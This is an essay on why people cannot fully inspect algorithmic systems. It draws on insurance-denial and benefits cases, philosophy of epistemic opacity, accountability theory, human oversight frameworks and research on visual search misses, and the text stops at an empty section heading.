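# Limited human capacity to inspect algorithmic systems, and the assumption of full observability

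## What would it take to inspect an algorithmic system completely?

In arguments about accountability for automated systems, full observability is the assumption that some person can access, review and correctly judge everything relevant in a system. An algorithmic system is software that makes or shapes decisions, together with its data, its records and the decisions themselves. Laws, company policies and ethical theories often rely on a person to catch such a system's mistakes, and whether that works depends largely on how much of the system the person can examine. Philosophers of science study the limits of such examination as epistemic opacity. Decision theorists use the related idea of partial observability, and writers on organisations discuss scarce attention.

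Many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to an investigation by ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, the American insurer Cigna handled claims for certain cheap tests and procedures through a system called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. An algorithm compared each claim with a list of treatments that Cigna accepted for each diagnosis and flagged the mismatches. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, and one doctor denied 121,000 in January and February. Cigna calls it "incorrect" to say that PXDX lets doctors reject claims without examining them. The dispute is still in court. Hoff (2026), in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*, reports that plaintiffs asked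 in October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million members.

Each of those claims is an item, meaning any unit that someone might examine. Log entries, lines of code and training examples are also items. The doctor is the inspector, a person who examines items and can report or stop a fault. Here, a fault is a denial that the patient's file does not support. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician, received such a denial for a $350 vitamin D test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his record and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

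Prevalence is the share of items that contain a fault. Appeals are a poor guide to it in Cigna's case, because the company expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has released error figures for a tool that matches the health condition a benefit claimant enters to a standard list, before a member of staff checks the result. The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits* reports that 65% of matches were wrong in the version used from 2020 to 2024, compared with 13% in its successor.

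The remaining quantity is capacity, which is the inspection time available in a period, or the number of items that time allows at a stated depth. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) writes the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L the time each one needs and C the time available. The doctor with 121,000 denials had about forty working days, so she handled about 3,000 claims a day. If she had done nothing else for eight hours a day, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. At five minutes a file, she could have read 96 a day, and her caseload would have needed more than thirty doctors. The physician who developed PXDX likewise told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors, so capacity is partly a budget decision.

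### Access, surveyability and detection

To inspect a system completely, a person needs access, surveyability and detection. She has access if the items to be inspected are available to her. The items are surveyable if she can check them all in the time she has. Detection means recognising a fault in an item while examining it. People often use "transparency" to cover all three, but any one of them can fail while the other two hold.

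A system cannot be inspected completely if someone withholds part of it. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, for closer review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department keeps some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system. Outside researchers could not examine those criteria, no matter how many there were or how much time and skill they had.

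If Cigna handed over all 300,000 files, reading them at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or about fourteen years of one person's full-time work. Each file might be legible, and the reader might correctly judge every one she reached, but the whole set would not be surveyable, and further disclosure would make it less so.

People can miss defects even when they have the item in front of them and enough time to inspect it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have diagnosed the fault. One study of 36 people cannot establish how common this is.

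*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that even an exhaustive trace of what an AI agent did may be unintelligible to the user who holds it and inaccessible to a third party whom the agent harmed. Calling a system inspectable therefore makes little sense without specifying who can inspect it.

### Opacity, and for whom

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, called a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at time t when X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at t. The process is essentially epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Studying the process may remove ordinary opacity, but not essential opacity. Humphreys held that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, since no human "can examine and justify every element" of the computation behind a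 simulation's output. He argued that the steps are too fast and too complex for an individual or a group to check.

He also insisted on what people can do in practice, and dismissed the idea of a future computer that calculates everything instantly as "a philosophical fantasy". A weather model that takes a million years to run is useless for forecasting. Likewise, an inspection that ends long after the claimant has lost her home does not help her.

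Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, analyse Humphreys's use of the word "know". They treat a computation as a justification, an argument whose steps lead from the inputs to the result, and distinguish two ways an agent can fail to know those steps. She lacks access to them if the machine produces and discards them faster than she can follow, or if her memory cannot hold them. She cannot survey them if she has every step in front of her but is unable to check them all against the rules. They borrowed the idea of surveying from the philosophy of mathematics. Thomas Tymoczko had called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand, and denied that the proof of the four-colour theorem was surveyable, since it required a computer to work through more than a thousand configurations.

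Durán and Formanek define a process as opaque when the agent "doesn't have access to and can't survey" all the steps. Read literally, this requires both failures, so a process would not be opaque to a person who had the complete code but no time to check it. Their argument implies that either failure is enough, since they raise the problem of checking "even granting full access" and define essential opacity as the impossibility of having access and surveying together. They also count a justification as surveyable if it is finite and can be checked in finite time, which on its own would allow a check lasting a billion years. The practical limit has to come from the agent, and they acknowledge that how much "finite" allows depends on who is checking.

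Opacity also depends on what the agent already understands. In their example, someone who knows a computer's circuits writes a program in machine code that prints "hello world". The program is opaque to most people but not to her, because she can justify each step. She may treat a familiar component as a single step without examining how it works inside. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) applies this point to machine learning, using the example of software that scores loan applicants. The teller who types in the data, the applicant, the engineer and the regulator's examiner each need to know different elements of the system. Zednik also takes Humphreys's "impossible" to mean impossible in practice, given limited time, money and computing power, so better tools can reduce what is impossible for a given person. *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (San Pedro García, 2024) argues that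 opacity comes in degrees. This fits the Cigna figures, since a doctor with ten seconds per claim can inspect less than one with five minutes, and neither sees everything.

Julian Newman disputes that opacity is permanent and blames it on poor software engineering. He argues that a well-built program consists of modules that people can understand and correct one at a time. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also creates opacity, because a module is useful precisely when it hides its details from whoever works with it. Both arguments seem right, since modules reduce what a person must hold in mind by letting her trust what someone else has checked instead of inspecting it herself.

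Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, identifies a deeper problem with the phrase "relevant elements". A person can know all the parts of a computation if it is divided into a few large pieces, but not if it is divided into single additions, and at that level it is less clear that every part matters. The same problem arises in choosing which items to inspect. When Cigna considered adding a test of the nervous system to the PXDX list, it estimated that the addition would lead it to deny more than 17,800 claims a year. Someone inspecting the list would have one entry to judge, while someone inspecting a year's denials would have more than 17,800. Inspecting the list would take far less time, but it would not show what any patient's file contained.

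Even a complete inspection might leave something out. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every computation in a simulation and has checked them all. She may still not understand how the steps fit together, or be able to say what would have happened if one of them had gone differently. Rejected claimants often ask this kind of question, such as whether another diagnosis code would have changed the answer, and checking the steps that did occur does not answer it. In a view they call computational reliabilism, Durán and Formanek base trust on evidence that the process is reliable rather than on a survey of every step.

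### Observability in decision theory

"Full observability" has a narrower technical meaning. Decision theorists model repeated choice under uncertainty as a Markov decision process. The world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the next state s′ follows with probability T(s′ | s, a). The process is fully observable if the agent learns the state before each choice. In a partially observable process she receives only an observation o, which occurs with probability O(o | s′, a). She therefore keeps a belief b, a probability for each possible state, and revises it by Bayes's rule:

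b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Suppose an inspector does not know whether an office runs the old or the new version of the DWP's matching tool, and considers each equally likely. The version is the state, and it does not change. Under full observability, she sees which version it is. Under partial observability, she might check one match and find it wrong. If 65% of the old version's matches are wrong, compared with 13% of the new version's, her probability for the old version rises from 0.5 to 0.65 / (0.65 + 0.13), or about 0.83.

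The everyday assumption of full observability is much stronger than the technical one. In the standard model, the agent reads each observation without effort, calculates without error and knows how likely each observation is in each state. A theorist can represent misjudgement as noise in O, or add a penalty for observing, but a system can be "fully observable" even if its inspector lacks the time or judgement to understand it. It also need not keep a history. The state contains what matters for the future, but an inspector who must explain why a claimant lost her benefit last March needs the past. A system could display all its variables on a screen, and count as fully observable, while the person watching followed almost none of it.

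### Counting the paths

Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, calculate how quickly programs become impossible to survey as they grow. Programs contain conditional instructions, such as "if the mass is below ten units, jump to line 100; otherwise carry on." Each two-way branch doubles the number of possible paths through the program, so two branches give four paths and three give eight. A program of M lines with a branch every N lines therefore has 2^(M/N) paths. Symons and Horner put the average in real software at about one branch for every ten lines, which gives a 1,000-line program 2^100 paths, or about 10^30.

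A tester who could run and assess one path per second, which is faster than a person can manage, would need about 10^30 seconds to test every path. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, or 4.4 × 10^17 seconds, so the job would take roughly 3 trillion times its age. (Symons and Horner round more coarsely, to 10^13 lifetimes of the universe.) A machine that tested a billion paths per second would still need nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Each doubling of speed allows only one more branch, or ten more lines of code, to be tested in the same time, and most scientific software has more than 50,000 lines.

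They set the practical ceiling at about 300 lines, the most that a team could test exhaustively in five to ten years. They give 2^30 as 10^8, but it is about 1.07 billion, and that many seconds is 34 years. Correcting the error lowers the ceiling only slightly, to about 280 lines, which would take eight and a half years.

The count of paths through the program's branches includes some that can never occur, because the conditions along them contradict one another. Many others do not matter, and Symons and Horner grant that nobody needs to test an airbag controller at 300 miles an hour. Durán and Formanek point out that mathematicians use induction to prove statements about infinitely many numbers, and a proof about a program can likewise cover all its paths at once. Symons and Horner reply that such methods require a well-behaved program, and that showing a program to be well behaved generally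 takes about as long as testing every path. Their claim is about software in general, so it leaves room for programs that engineers deliberately keep simple, such as typical pacemaker software. Symons and Horner also argue, more contentiously, that statistical sampling of paths cannot substitute for testing them all.

The example matters for accountability because nothing in it is secret. A thousand lines of code fill perhaps twenty printed pages, and a competent programmer could read them in an afternoon. If an agency published them, everyone would have full access. But no reader could test every path the program might take, or tell from reading the code which path contained the fault.

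Publishing more information about an algorithmic system also demands more attention from the people who inspect it. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, published in 1971, Herbert Simon wrote that information uses up the attention of those who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". A 2018 set of reading notes with the same title highlights the essay's point that the burden of information falls more on those who consume it. Simon concluded, in a passage quoted in Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and Organizations*, that people then need to allocate their attention efficiently among more sources than they can take in. If an agency responds to critics by releasing ten times as many log entries without adding inspectors, it widens access but leaves inspectors a tenth of the time for each entry.

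## Which ethical arguments assume complete inspection?

Many arguments for publishing the workings of an algorithmic system, or for putting a person in charge of it, have the following form:

1. If the system is at fault, the fault shows in its items.
2. The items are accessible to an inspector, who may be an official or any member of the public.
3. The inspector can go through the items and recognise the faults. (Writers usually leave this premise unstated.)
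4. Therefore the inspector, or a public that learns what she found, can hold the system to account.

If someone argues that an agency should publish its code so that citizens can hold it to account, they state the premise that publication gives citizens access. They leave unstated the premise that citizens can survey all of the code and detect any faults in it. Together, the two premises amount to full observability.

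Other steps in the argument can also fail. Some faults do not show in any single item. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a case that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission brought against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose hiring software filtered out applicants over 55. One rejected 60-year-old would look like any other unsuccessful applicant, and the commission found the pattern only by comparing outputs across many people. The company settled for $365,000. An inspector may also find a fault but have no power to hold anyone accountable, so the conclusion depends on institutions as well as inspection.

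The unstated premise could mean either complete inspection, in which the inspector can examine and correctly judge all the items, or inspection on demand, in which she can do so for any one item she picks. Complete inspection implies inspection on demand, but the reverse is not true, because an inspector might have time to check any one of Cigna's denied claims but not all of them.

Whether an ethical argument assumes complete inspection or only inspection on demand depends on the guarantee it is used to support. An insurer that promises that no wrongful denial will reach a patient needs complete inspection. If it promises only to correct wrongful denials that patients report, inspection on demand is enough, because each complaint identifies the file to check. Without a complaint, an accident or an odd statistic to direct her, an inspector who can open any file has no particular reason to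 open the faulty one.

### From transparency to accountability

Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an agency or an official, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about the European Union, but much of the later work on algorithmic systems uses his definition.

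He points out that transparency falls short of accountability in this sense, because publishing information does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise it. A forum can also begin by hearing the actor's account and questioning it, without first inspecting items. Suppose a state insurance regulator asked an insurer why its doctors spent so little time on each denial. The regulator could ask this without opening any patient's file, and the insurer would have to explain. If the answer seemed inadequate, the regulator would want to read some files, so it would need the power to call for any of them, though it would not need to read them all.

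Bovens's account of accountability requires at most inspection on demand. He judges an accountability arrangement by whether the forum has enough investigative power to reveal corruption or mismanagement, and whether the available sanctions are strong enough to prevent it. Accountability in his sense mostly happens after the event, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also notes, so a forum can often start from a known failure and work back to the items that explain it. Bovens observes that a forum can hold the organisation answerable for the overall result when outsiders cannot tell which of many officials caused the failure.

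Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticize the inference that people who can see a system can govern it. In *Seeing without knowing*, they describe the reasoning behind it, that observation produces insight, which produces the knowledge people need to hold a system accountable. They list ten limits to this reasoning, several of which apply directly to the numbered premises.

Some information never exists in a form that anyone could hand over. A program might compute a variable that corresponds to an applicant's race, hold it in memory for a moment and discard it, so a freedom-of-information request could not obtain it. If a system keeps learning, even its complete code, training data and test data show only how it worked at one moment. Surveyability fails when an organisation answers a request for records by printing hundreds of reams of paper, which makes the incriminating page available but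 very hard to find. Ananny and Crawford also recall that Google's Photos application labelled Black people as gorillas. Its engineers had total access to the system and could see that the output was wrong, but they could not say precisely where the error arose. Disclosure may also achieve nothing if the people it exposes do not fear exposure. The companies that trade in personal data have so far withstood calls for openness.

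These points show that access is not enough for accountability, but it is less clear who claims that it is. Ananny and Crawford count Nicholas Diakopoulos among the writers whose proposals rest on algorithmic transparency, yet they take the example of the discarded variable from him. He warns that some facts about a system will never be available for disclosure, so he does not assume full observability. The assumption seems to be more common in how people use the word "transparency" than in the arguments of its careful defenders.

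Ananny and Crawford's alternative would give an inspector more to examine. They hold that a system "needs to be understood to be governed", and that observers should look across the people, software and institutions that make it up instead of peering inside one component. But governing a system does not always require so much understanding. A court could order an insurer to pay a wrongly denied claim without learning how the software had matched it. Ananny and Crawford do allow for systems that nobody understands well enough, suggesting that if even people with a total view of a system cannot describe its failures, the question may be whether anyone should build it at all.

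Disclosure can serve a purpose other than finding faults. *Transparency's AI Problem*, an essay from the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argues that US governments should require their software vendors to be open so that communities can take part in deciding how officials use AI. For this, the public needs to know which systems the government uses, how they work and what effects they have, but nobody has to check every decision for mistakes.

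The essay is mainly about access. The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 covers records that a federal agency controls, which often excludes those of its contractors. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA received dozens of requests for information, but the Act did not cover the records of United Space Alliance, the contractor with major responsibility for the shuttle. One study of AI in federal agencies identified 157 uses, nearly half of which came from commercial vendors or partnerships with them. The essay also acknowledges that businesses now make the overwhelming majority of requests under the Act. A law can therefore give everyone access and still be used mostly by people looking for commercial information.

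### Decisions that people can understand

Another group of arguments concerns legitimacy, which a public decision-making process must have to exercise rightful authority over people. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government that algorithms organise and structure. He distinguishes the concern that such systems collect people's data covertly (hiddenness) from the concern that they work in ways human reason cannot follow (opacity), and his argument is about opacity.

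Danaher thinks the legitimacy of a procedure depends on both its results and the procedure itself, so a gain in one may have to be weighed against a loss in the other. Danaher therefore rejects two pure views of legitimacy. Pure instrumentalists judge a procedure only by its results, which could justify cruelty to witnesses if it produced more accurate verdicts. Pure proceduralists judge it only by qualities such as whether the people affected can understand it and contribute to it, which could justify a respectful process that reliably led to bad decisions.

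Danaher models the threat from algorithmic decision-making on David Estlund's argument about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If there are correct outcomes by which to judge a procedure, some people are better than others at identifying them, and legitimacy depends on reaching them, then it seems to follow that these people should have most of the authority. Danaher worries that people may similarly hand decisions to an algorithmic system because it identifies good outcomes better than they do, and so lose opportunities to take part in public decisions or understand them.

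Danaher takes from the legal scholar Tal Zarsky the idea that a system is interpretable if someone can reduce its workings to an explanation in human language. Full observability is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of comprehension. A patient could understand the rule "we do not pay for this test for this diagnosis" without seeing anyone else's file, and Beisbart's imaginary scientist Susan could check every step of a simulation without understanding it.

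Complete inspection would be an implausible condition of legitimacy. No citizen has ever been able to review every decision of a national tax office, so if legitimacy required this, no large state would have been legitimate even before computers. Danaher's argument does not commit him to that conclusion, but he does need something like detection, since he warns that people who supervise a system they cannot interpret may be unable to second-guess it.

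Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, accepts that opacity can make government illegitimate, but holds that it does so only by leading to violations of the public's rights and of obligations owed to the public. If so, a partly opaque system might be legitimate as long as other protections prevented those violations, and inspection would matter only as one such protection. Volkov also argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these obligations in the relevant sense. A critic might reply that the officials who adopt the algorithms are subject to these obligations, and direct the argument at the officials.

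Philosophers who defend a duty to explain come closer to assuming that systems can be inspected on demand. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to explanations because they need them to defend their interests within the institutions that make decisions about them. Seth Lazar argues that the powerful must be able to explain their decisions and the computational tools behind them, so that reasonably competent members of a community can determine whether power over them is legitimate. Neither argument requires one person to examine every decision.

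Both do require that explanations be true. An insurer could give a patient a clear, polite and false reason for a denial, and she would not know unless she or someone acting for her could compare the reason with what the system did. Lazar's requirement is harder to meet. A patient can ask about her own case, but a community wants to know whether the whole system treats people properly. It will not find out from a handful of sound explanations if the system wrongs one person in ten thousand.

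### Human oversight as a safeguard

The assumption of complete inspection is easiest to find in promises about human oversight. An organisation may assure people that someone reviews every decision before it takes effect, and that no wrongful decision will therefore get through. This is guaranteed only if the reviewer sees every decision, has time for each one and recognises every fault. Some statutory duties of review encourage this kind of assurance. The main philosophical accounts of oversight require less than complete inspection.

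In 2018, the philosophers of technology Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for "meaningful human control". The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners demanded that people keep control over the use of force. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for what the system does.

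A benefits system would satisfy the tracking condition if, for example, a new medical letter changed its decision whenever the department's reasons for paying the benefit made the letter relevant. This is a matter of how the system would behave in different circumstances, and it could be true while nobody was watching. Conversely, an official could read every output of a system that ignored medical letters, and her reading alone would not make the system respond to them. Tracing requires a person who understands the system's abilities and likely effects, which she might learn from testing and training without having seen most of its decisions. (How much she must know before others can fairly blame her is a further question.)

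The definitions of tracking and tracing therefore require neither complete inspection nor inspection on demand. But a claim that a particular system meets them does need support from inspection. The obvious evidence is the system's tests and past decisions, and an inspector who has seen few of them should be less confident in the claim. Limited inspection makes human control harder to verify, but it does not show that control is absent.

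Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects. Someone whose stop button does not work lacks it.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
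- Self-control: she can decide on a course of action and carry it through. This includes keeping her attention on the task, so a job watching autonomous vehicles may be too dull for a normal person to do effectively.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions system might use the power to override it to reject more applicants of colour.

On their account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so they summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The conditions help distinguish failures that look alike from outside. A doctor with ten seconds for each insurance claim has causal power, because she can refuse to sign the denial. She may also intend to treat patients fairly. But she can hardly have epistemic access to a patient's medical history in that time, and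 more authority would not help.

Sterz and colleagues explicitly reject full observability. They write that overseers do not need "perfect knowledge" and may be ignorant of some aspects of a situation as long as they know enough to achieve their objectives. They leave open how much is enough, because it varies with the context. This is reasonable, but an ambitious objective can still require full observability. A worker who watches a factory robot to stop it from injuring anyone can ignore most of what it does, but an official who aims to prevent every unfair rejection by a hiring system knows enough only if she can recognise every one.

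One of their suggestions is to have software select the outputs that a person reviews. Suppose a tool cleared 900 of 1,000 job applications as obviously fair and left 100 for the reviewer. At five minutes each, she would need a little over eight hours instead of 83. But if the tool had wrongly cleared nine of the 900, she would never see them, however carefully she read the rest. She is more effective on the applications that reach her, but someone now has to check how accurate the tool is.

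Oversight and accountability can also conflict. Sterz and colleagues use Bovens's definition of accountability, and expect that people who know they must explain themselves will often pay closer attention. But if an overseer must file a report whenever she overrides the system, and expects to have trouble justifying her decision, she may not override a bad output.

### An ideal to approach, and a deterrent

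Defenders of openness can accept that nobody will ever completely inspect a large system and still treat complete inspection as an ideal. Scientists aim for accuracy even though no measurement is perfect, and a public that can see a third of a system's records seems better placed than one that can see none.

This reply works if each step towards the ideal improves inspection, which is not always true. More records can leave inspectors less time for each one. Openness can also harm people whom accountability should protect. Ananny and Crawford point out that it may expose vulnerable groups to hostile authorities. Their example is the people who organised the escape of slaves in the United States, who depended on secrecy. The ideal is more useful to a reformer who specifies whether she wants to improve access, surveyability or detection, and how the change will affect the other two.

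Defenders can also say that openness works by deterrence, so it matters little how many people look. Jeremy Bentham thought that "the more strictly we are watched, the better we behave". Similarly, Bovens defines accountability by the possibility of sanctions rather than their use, and observes that many actors anticipate a forum's criticism and adjust their policies in advance. His best example is school inspectors in the Netherlands and Britain, who put their reports on individual schools online. He found little evidence that many parents complained or moved their children because of the detailed reports, but head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public.

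Deterrence clearly does not need complete inspection. It needs a chance of exposure high enough, given the consequences, to outweigh the gain from misconduct. This is probably the best defence of openness when inspection is limited, but it covers only some faults. The prospect of publicity can dissuade an official from hiding a fault only if she has noticed it. That prospect may also lead her to test the system more thoroughly, but she is then an inspector with limited time and skill herself.

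Openness may also make what is disclosed less informative. In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, the philosopher Onora O'Neill warned that transparency can encourage evasion, and that head teachers and employers may write "blandly uninformative" reports and references. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* develops O'Neill's argument, adding that experts who must justify themselves to the public may come to act only on reasons that non-experts can follow. Together, these observations suggest that public scrutiny could make head teachers feel more answerable while making their reports less useful.

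### Records and usable evidence

Recent research separates recording what a system did from giving someone evidence she can act on. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, distinguish records *from* a system, such as logs of its actions and results, from records *about* it, such as risk assessments, test data and staff manuals. An inspector might see in a log that software rejected a claim, but without the manual she may be unable to tell that it should not have.

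Chappidi and colleagues say the information an organisation gives a forum should be relevant, accurate, comprehensible to that forum and proportionate to the transparency required. A complete record could fail this standard by being too large or too technical. They also argue that record-keeping changes what it records, because organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. They call this accountability capture, adapting an idea Philip Agre proposed in 1993. In one of their examples, an employer monitors office attendance by counting how often staff tap their cards at the door. An inspector could verify every tap and still learn little about how well anyone worked. Their survey of 100 practitioners found that record-keeping was widespread and that some employees resisted it.

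Public documents about AI agents contain much more information about what the agents do than about how people can respond. *When Agents Act Unwatched* reports an audit of 63 public research papers, technical documents and policy sources. Of these, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces. Only six clearly showed when someone could intervene, four showed whether the agent's work was independently checked, two showed how to recover from a wrong action, and one showed how an affected person could challenge it. The researchers chose the documents for their detail, so the audit cannot show how common these controls are in practice. Companies may also have controls that they do not describe publicly.

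The paper treats a log as possible evidence within an accountability procedure, not as the procedure itself. If an agent that manages bookings cancels another passenger's trip, the operator may have a complete trace of the cancellation while the passenger has received no notice, has no reference number and does not know where to ask for a correction. The timing of a check also matters. If the agent asks for approval only after it has made a payment, a reviewer may judge the request perfectly but too late to prevent the loss.

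Stewart similarly distinguishes an explanation from the means to contest a decision. A lender might tell a rejected applicant that her credit history was too short and her debts too high for her income. She understands the reason, but she cannot check whether the lender assessed her data accurately, test whether different figures would have changed the result, or compare her treatment with that of similar applicants. Even with such evidence, she would need somewhere to take it, clear standards for judging her challenge, and a correction if she succeeded.

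Stewart coded 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, 120 of them resolved, to see how access to evidence relates to results. Success meant a favourable judgment or order, a formal finding by a regulator, or a settlement of at least $50,000. Challengers succeeded in one of the 11 resolved cases in which they had no access to evidence, compared with 101 of the 109 in which they had some. In 58 of those 109 cases they had only partial access, meaning that they had the system's outputs, or could infer patterns from aggregate data, but lacked its inputs or logic. They succeeded in 56 of the 58 without anything close to full observability.

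The figures do not show that access causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. People with strong claims are more likely to go to court and to obtain evidence, and only 11 cases lacked access. Part of the correlation also comes from the coding. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims remained general. People who can make specific claims would probably do better anyway. Challengers also lost all six cases against online platforms despite having full access, because a US law known as Section 230 shielded the companies from liability.

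Stewart proposes giving people a right to test the system that made a decision about them by changing the inputs and seeing whether the outcome changes. A rejected borrower could enter a lower debt or a longer credit history and use the results in an appeal, and the lender would not have to reveal how its model works. Cigna's patients could use the same method to find out whether another diagnosis code would have led to payment.

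## Why do inspectors miss faults they are looking at?

Complete inspection and inspection on demand both depend on the inspector noticing faults. Her miss rate is the share of the faulty items she examines that she passes. Psychologists have studied these misses since the 1940s, mostly by asking people to search pictures or watch displays for something that seldom appears.

### Sensitivity and criterion

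Suppose two officials review the same 1,000 benefit decisions, and the first catches more of the wrong ones. She may be better at telling wrong decisions from right ones, or she may be more willing to object. Signal detection theory, a model of yes-or-no judgements from uncertain evidence, separates these two possibilities.

In the model, each item gives the inspector some amount of evidence that it is faulty. Faulty items give more on average than sound ones, but the two ranges overlap. She reports a fault whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Her sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between them, so a higher c means that she wants more evidence before she reports anything. If H is the share of faulty items she reports, F the share of sound items she reports (her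 false alarm rate), and z the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

An inspector who reports 84% of faulty items and 16% of sound ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of about 0. She examines 100,000 items, of which 1,000 are faulty. The table shows what happens if she becomes stricter but her sensitivity stays the same.

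| Criterion (c) | Faults passed | Sound items reported | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 159 | 15,707 | 15,866 |
| 0.5 | 309 | 6,614 | 6,923 |
| 1 | 500 | 2,252 | 2,752 |
| 2.3 | 903 | 48 | 951 |

The last row gives the fewest mistakes possible at this prevalence and sensitivity, so an inspector who considered a missed fault and a false alarm equally bad would do best to let nine in ten faults through. If a missed fault did as much harm as 99 false alarms, her best criterion would be 0. A high miss rate may therefore reflect how the inspector or her employer weighs a missed fault against the trouble of a false alarm, rather than carelessness.

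The share of faults an inspector catches is not enough to judge her performance. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that this share can change with either sensitivity or criterion. To tell which has changed, an agency must also count false alarms.

### Rare faults

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) drew wide attention to it with an experiment in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, where people looked for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When the share of pictures containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

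If 1,000 of 100,000 items are faulty, inspectors will let 70 faults through at a 7% miss rate and 300 at a 30% miss rate. An employer who tested its inspectors on practice files, half of them faulty, might expect 70 and get 300. If half of the 100,000 items were faulty, inspectors would let 3,500 faults through even at the 7% rate. Making faults 50 times rarer would therefore reduce the number that get through only about twelvefold, because the miss rate would rise from 7% to 30%.

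How often each kind of fault appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players look for 78 illegal items in airport luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An inspector who finds faults every hour might therefore still miss a kind that appears once a year.

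Experts also show the effect in their own workplace. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of an urban hospital's breast-screening service. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer remained rare in the radiologists' daily practice. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers during routine screening than in that session.

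Most of the change seems to be in the criterion. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. Each compared people's answers when 1–30% of trials contained a target with their answers when 40–60% did. The differences are given as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. For the criterion, g was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), meaning that people were stricter about reporting a target when targets were rare. For sensitivity, g was 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

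The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals favour striking results, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The direction of the shift is more certain, since Caruso and colleagues expect nearly all future studies to find a stricter criterion too.

Telling people after every trial whether they were right makes the effect stronger. The shift in criterion was 0.97 larger in studies that did this than in studies that gave no feedback. A likely reason is that when targets are rare, most feedback confirms that nothing was there, which teaches people to expect nothing. Feedback after a block of trials made no detectable difference, but all the evidence on that came from one publication.

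A criterion describes an inspector's answers but doesn't show whether she looked at the fault before answering. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, cite an eye-tracking study in which 76% of misses happened because people stopped searching before their eyes reached the target. In the rest, they looked at the target and rejected it. An inspector can similarly sign off a file without reading the page that contains the fault.

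Giving up early cannot be the whole explanation. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues showed some people a continuous stream of 24 shapes drifting across a screen for 24 minutes. They pressed a key when they saw the target and could not end the search. They still missed rare targets more often than common ones, by about as much as people who searched still pictures, and they found fewer targets overall than that group.

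### When the idea of a fault widens

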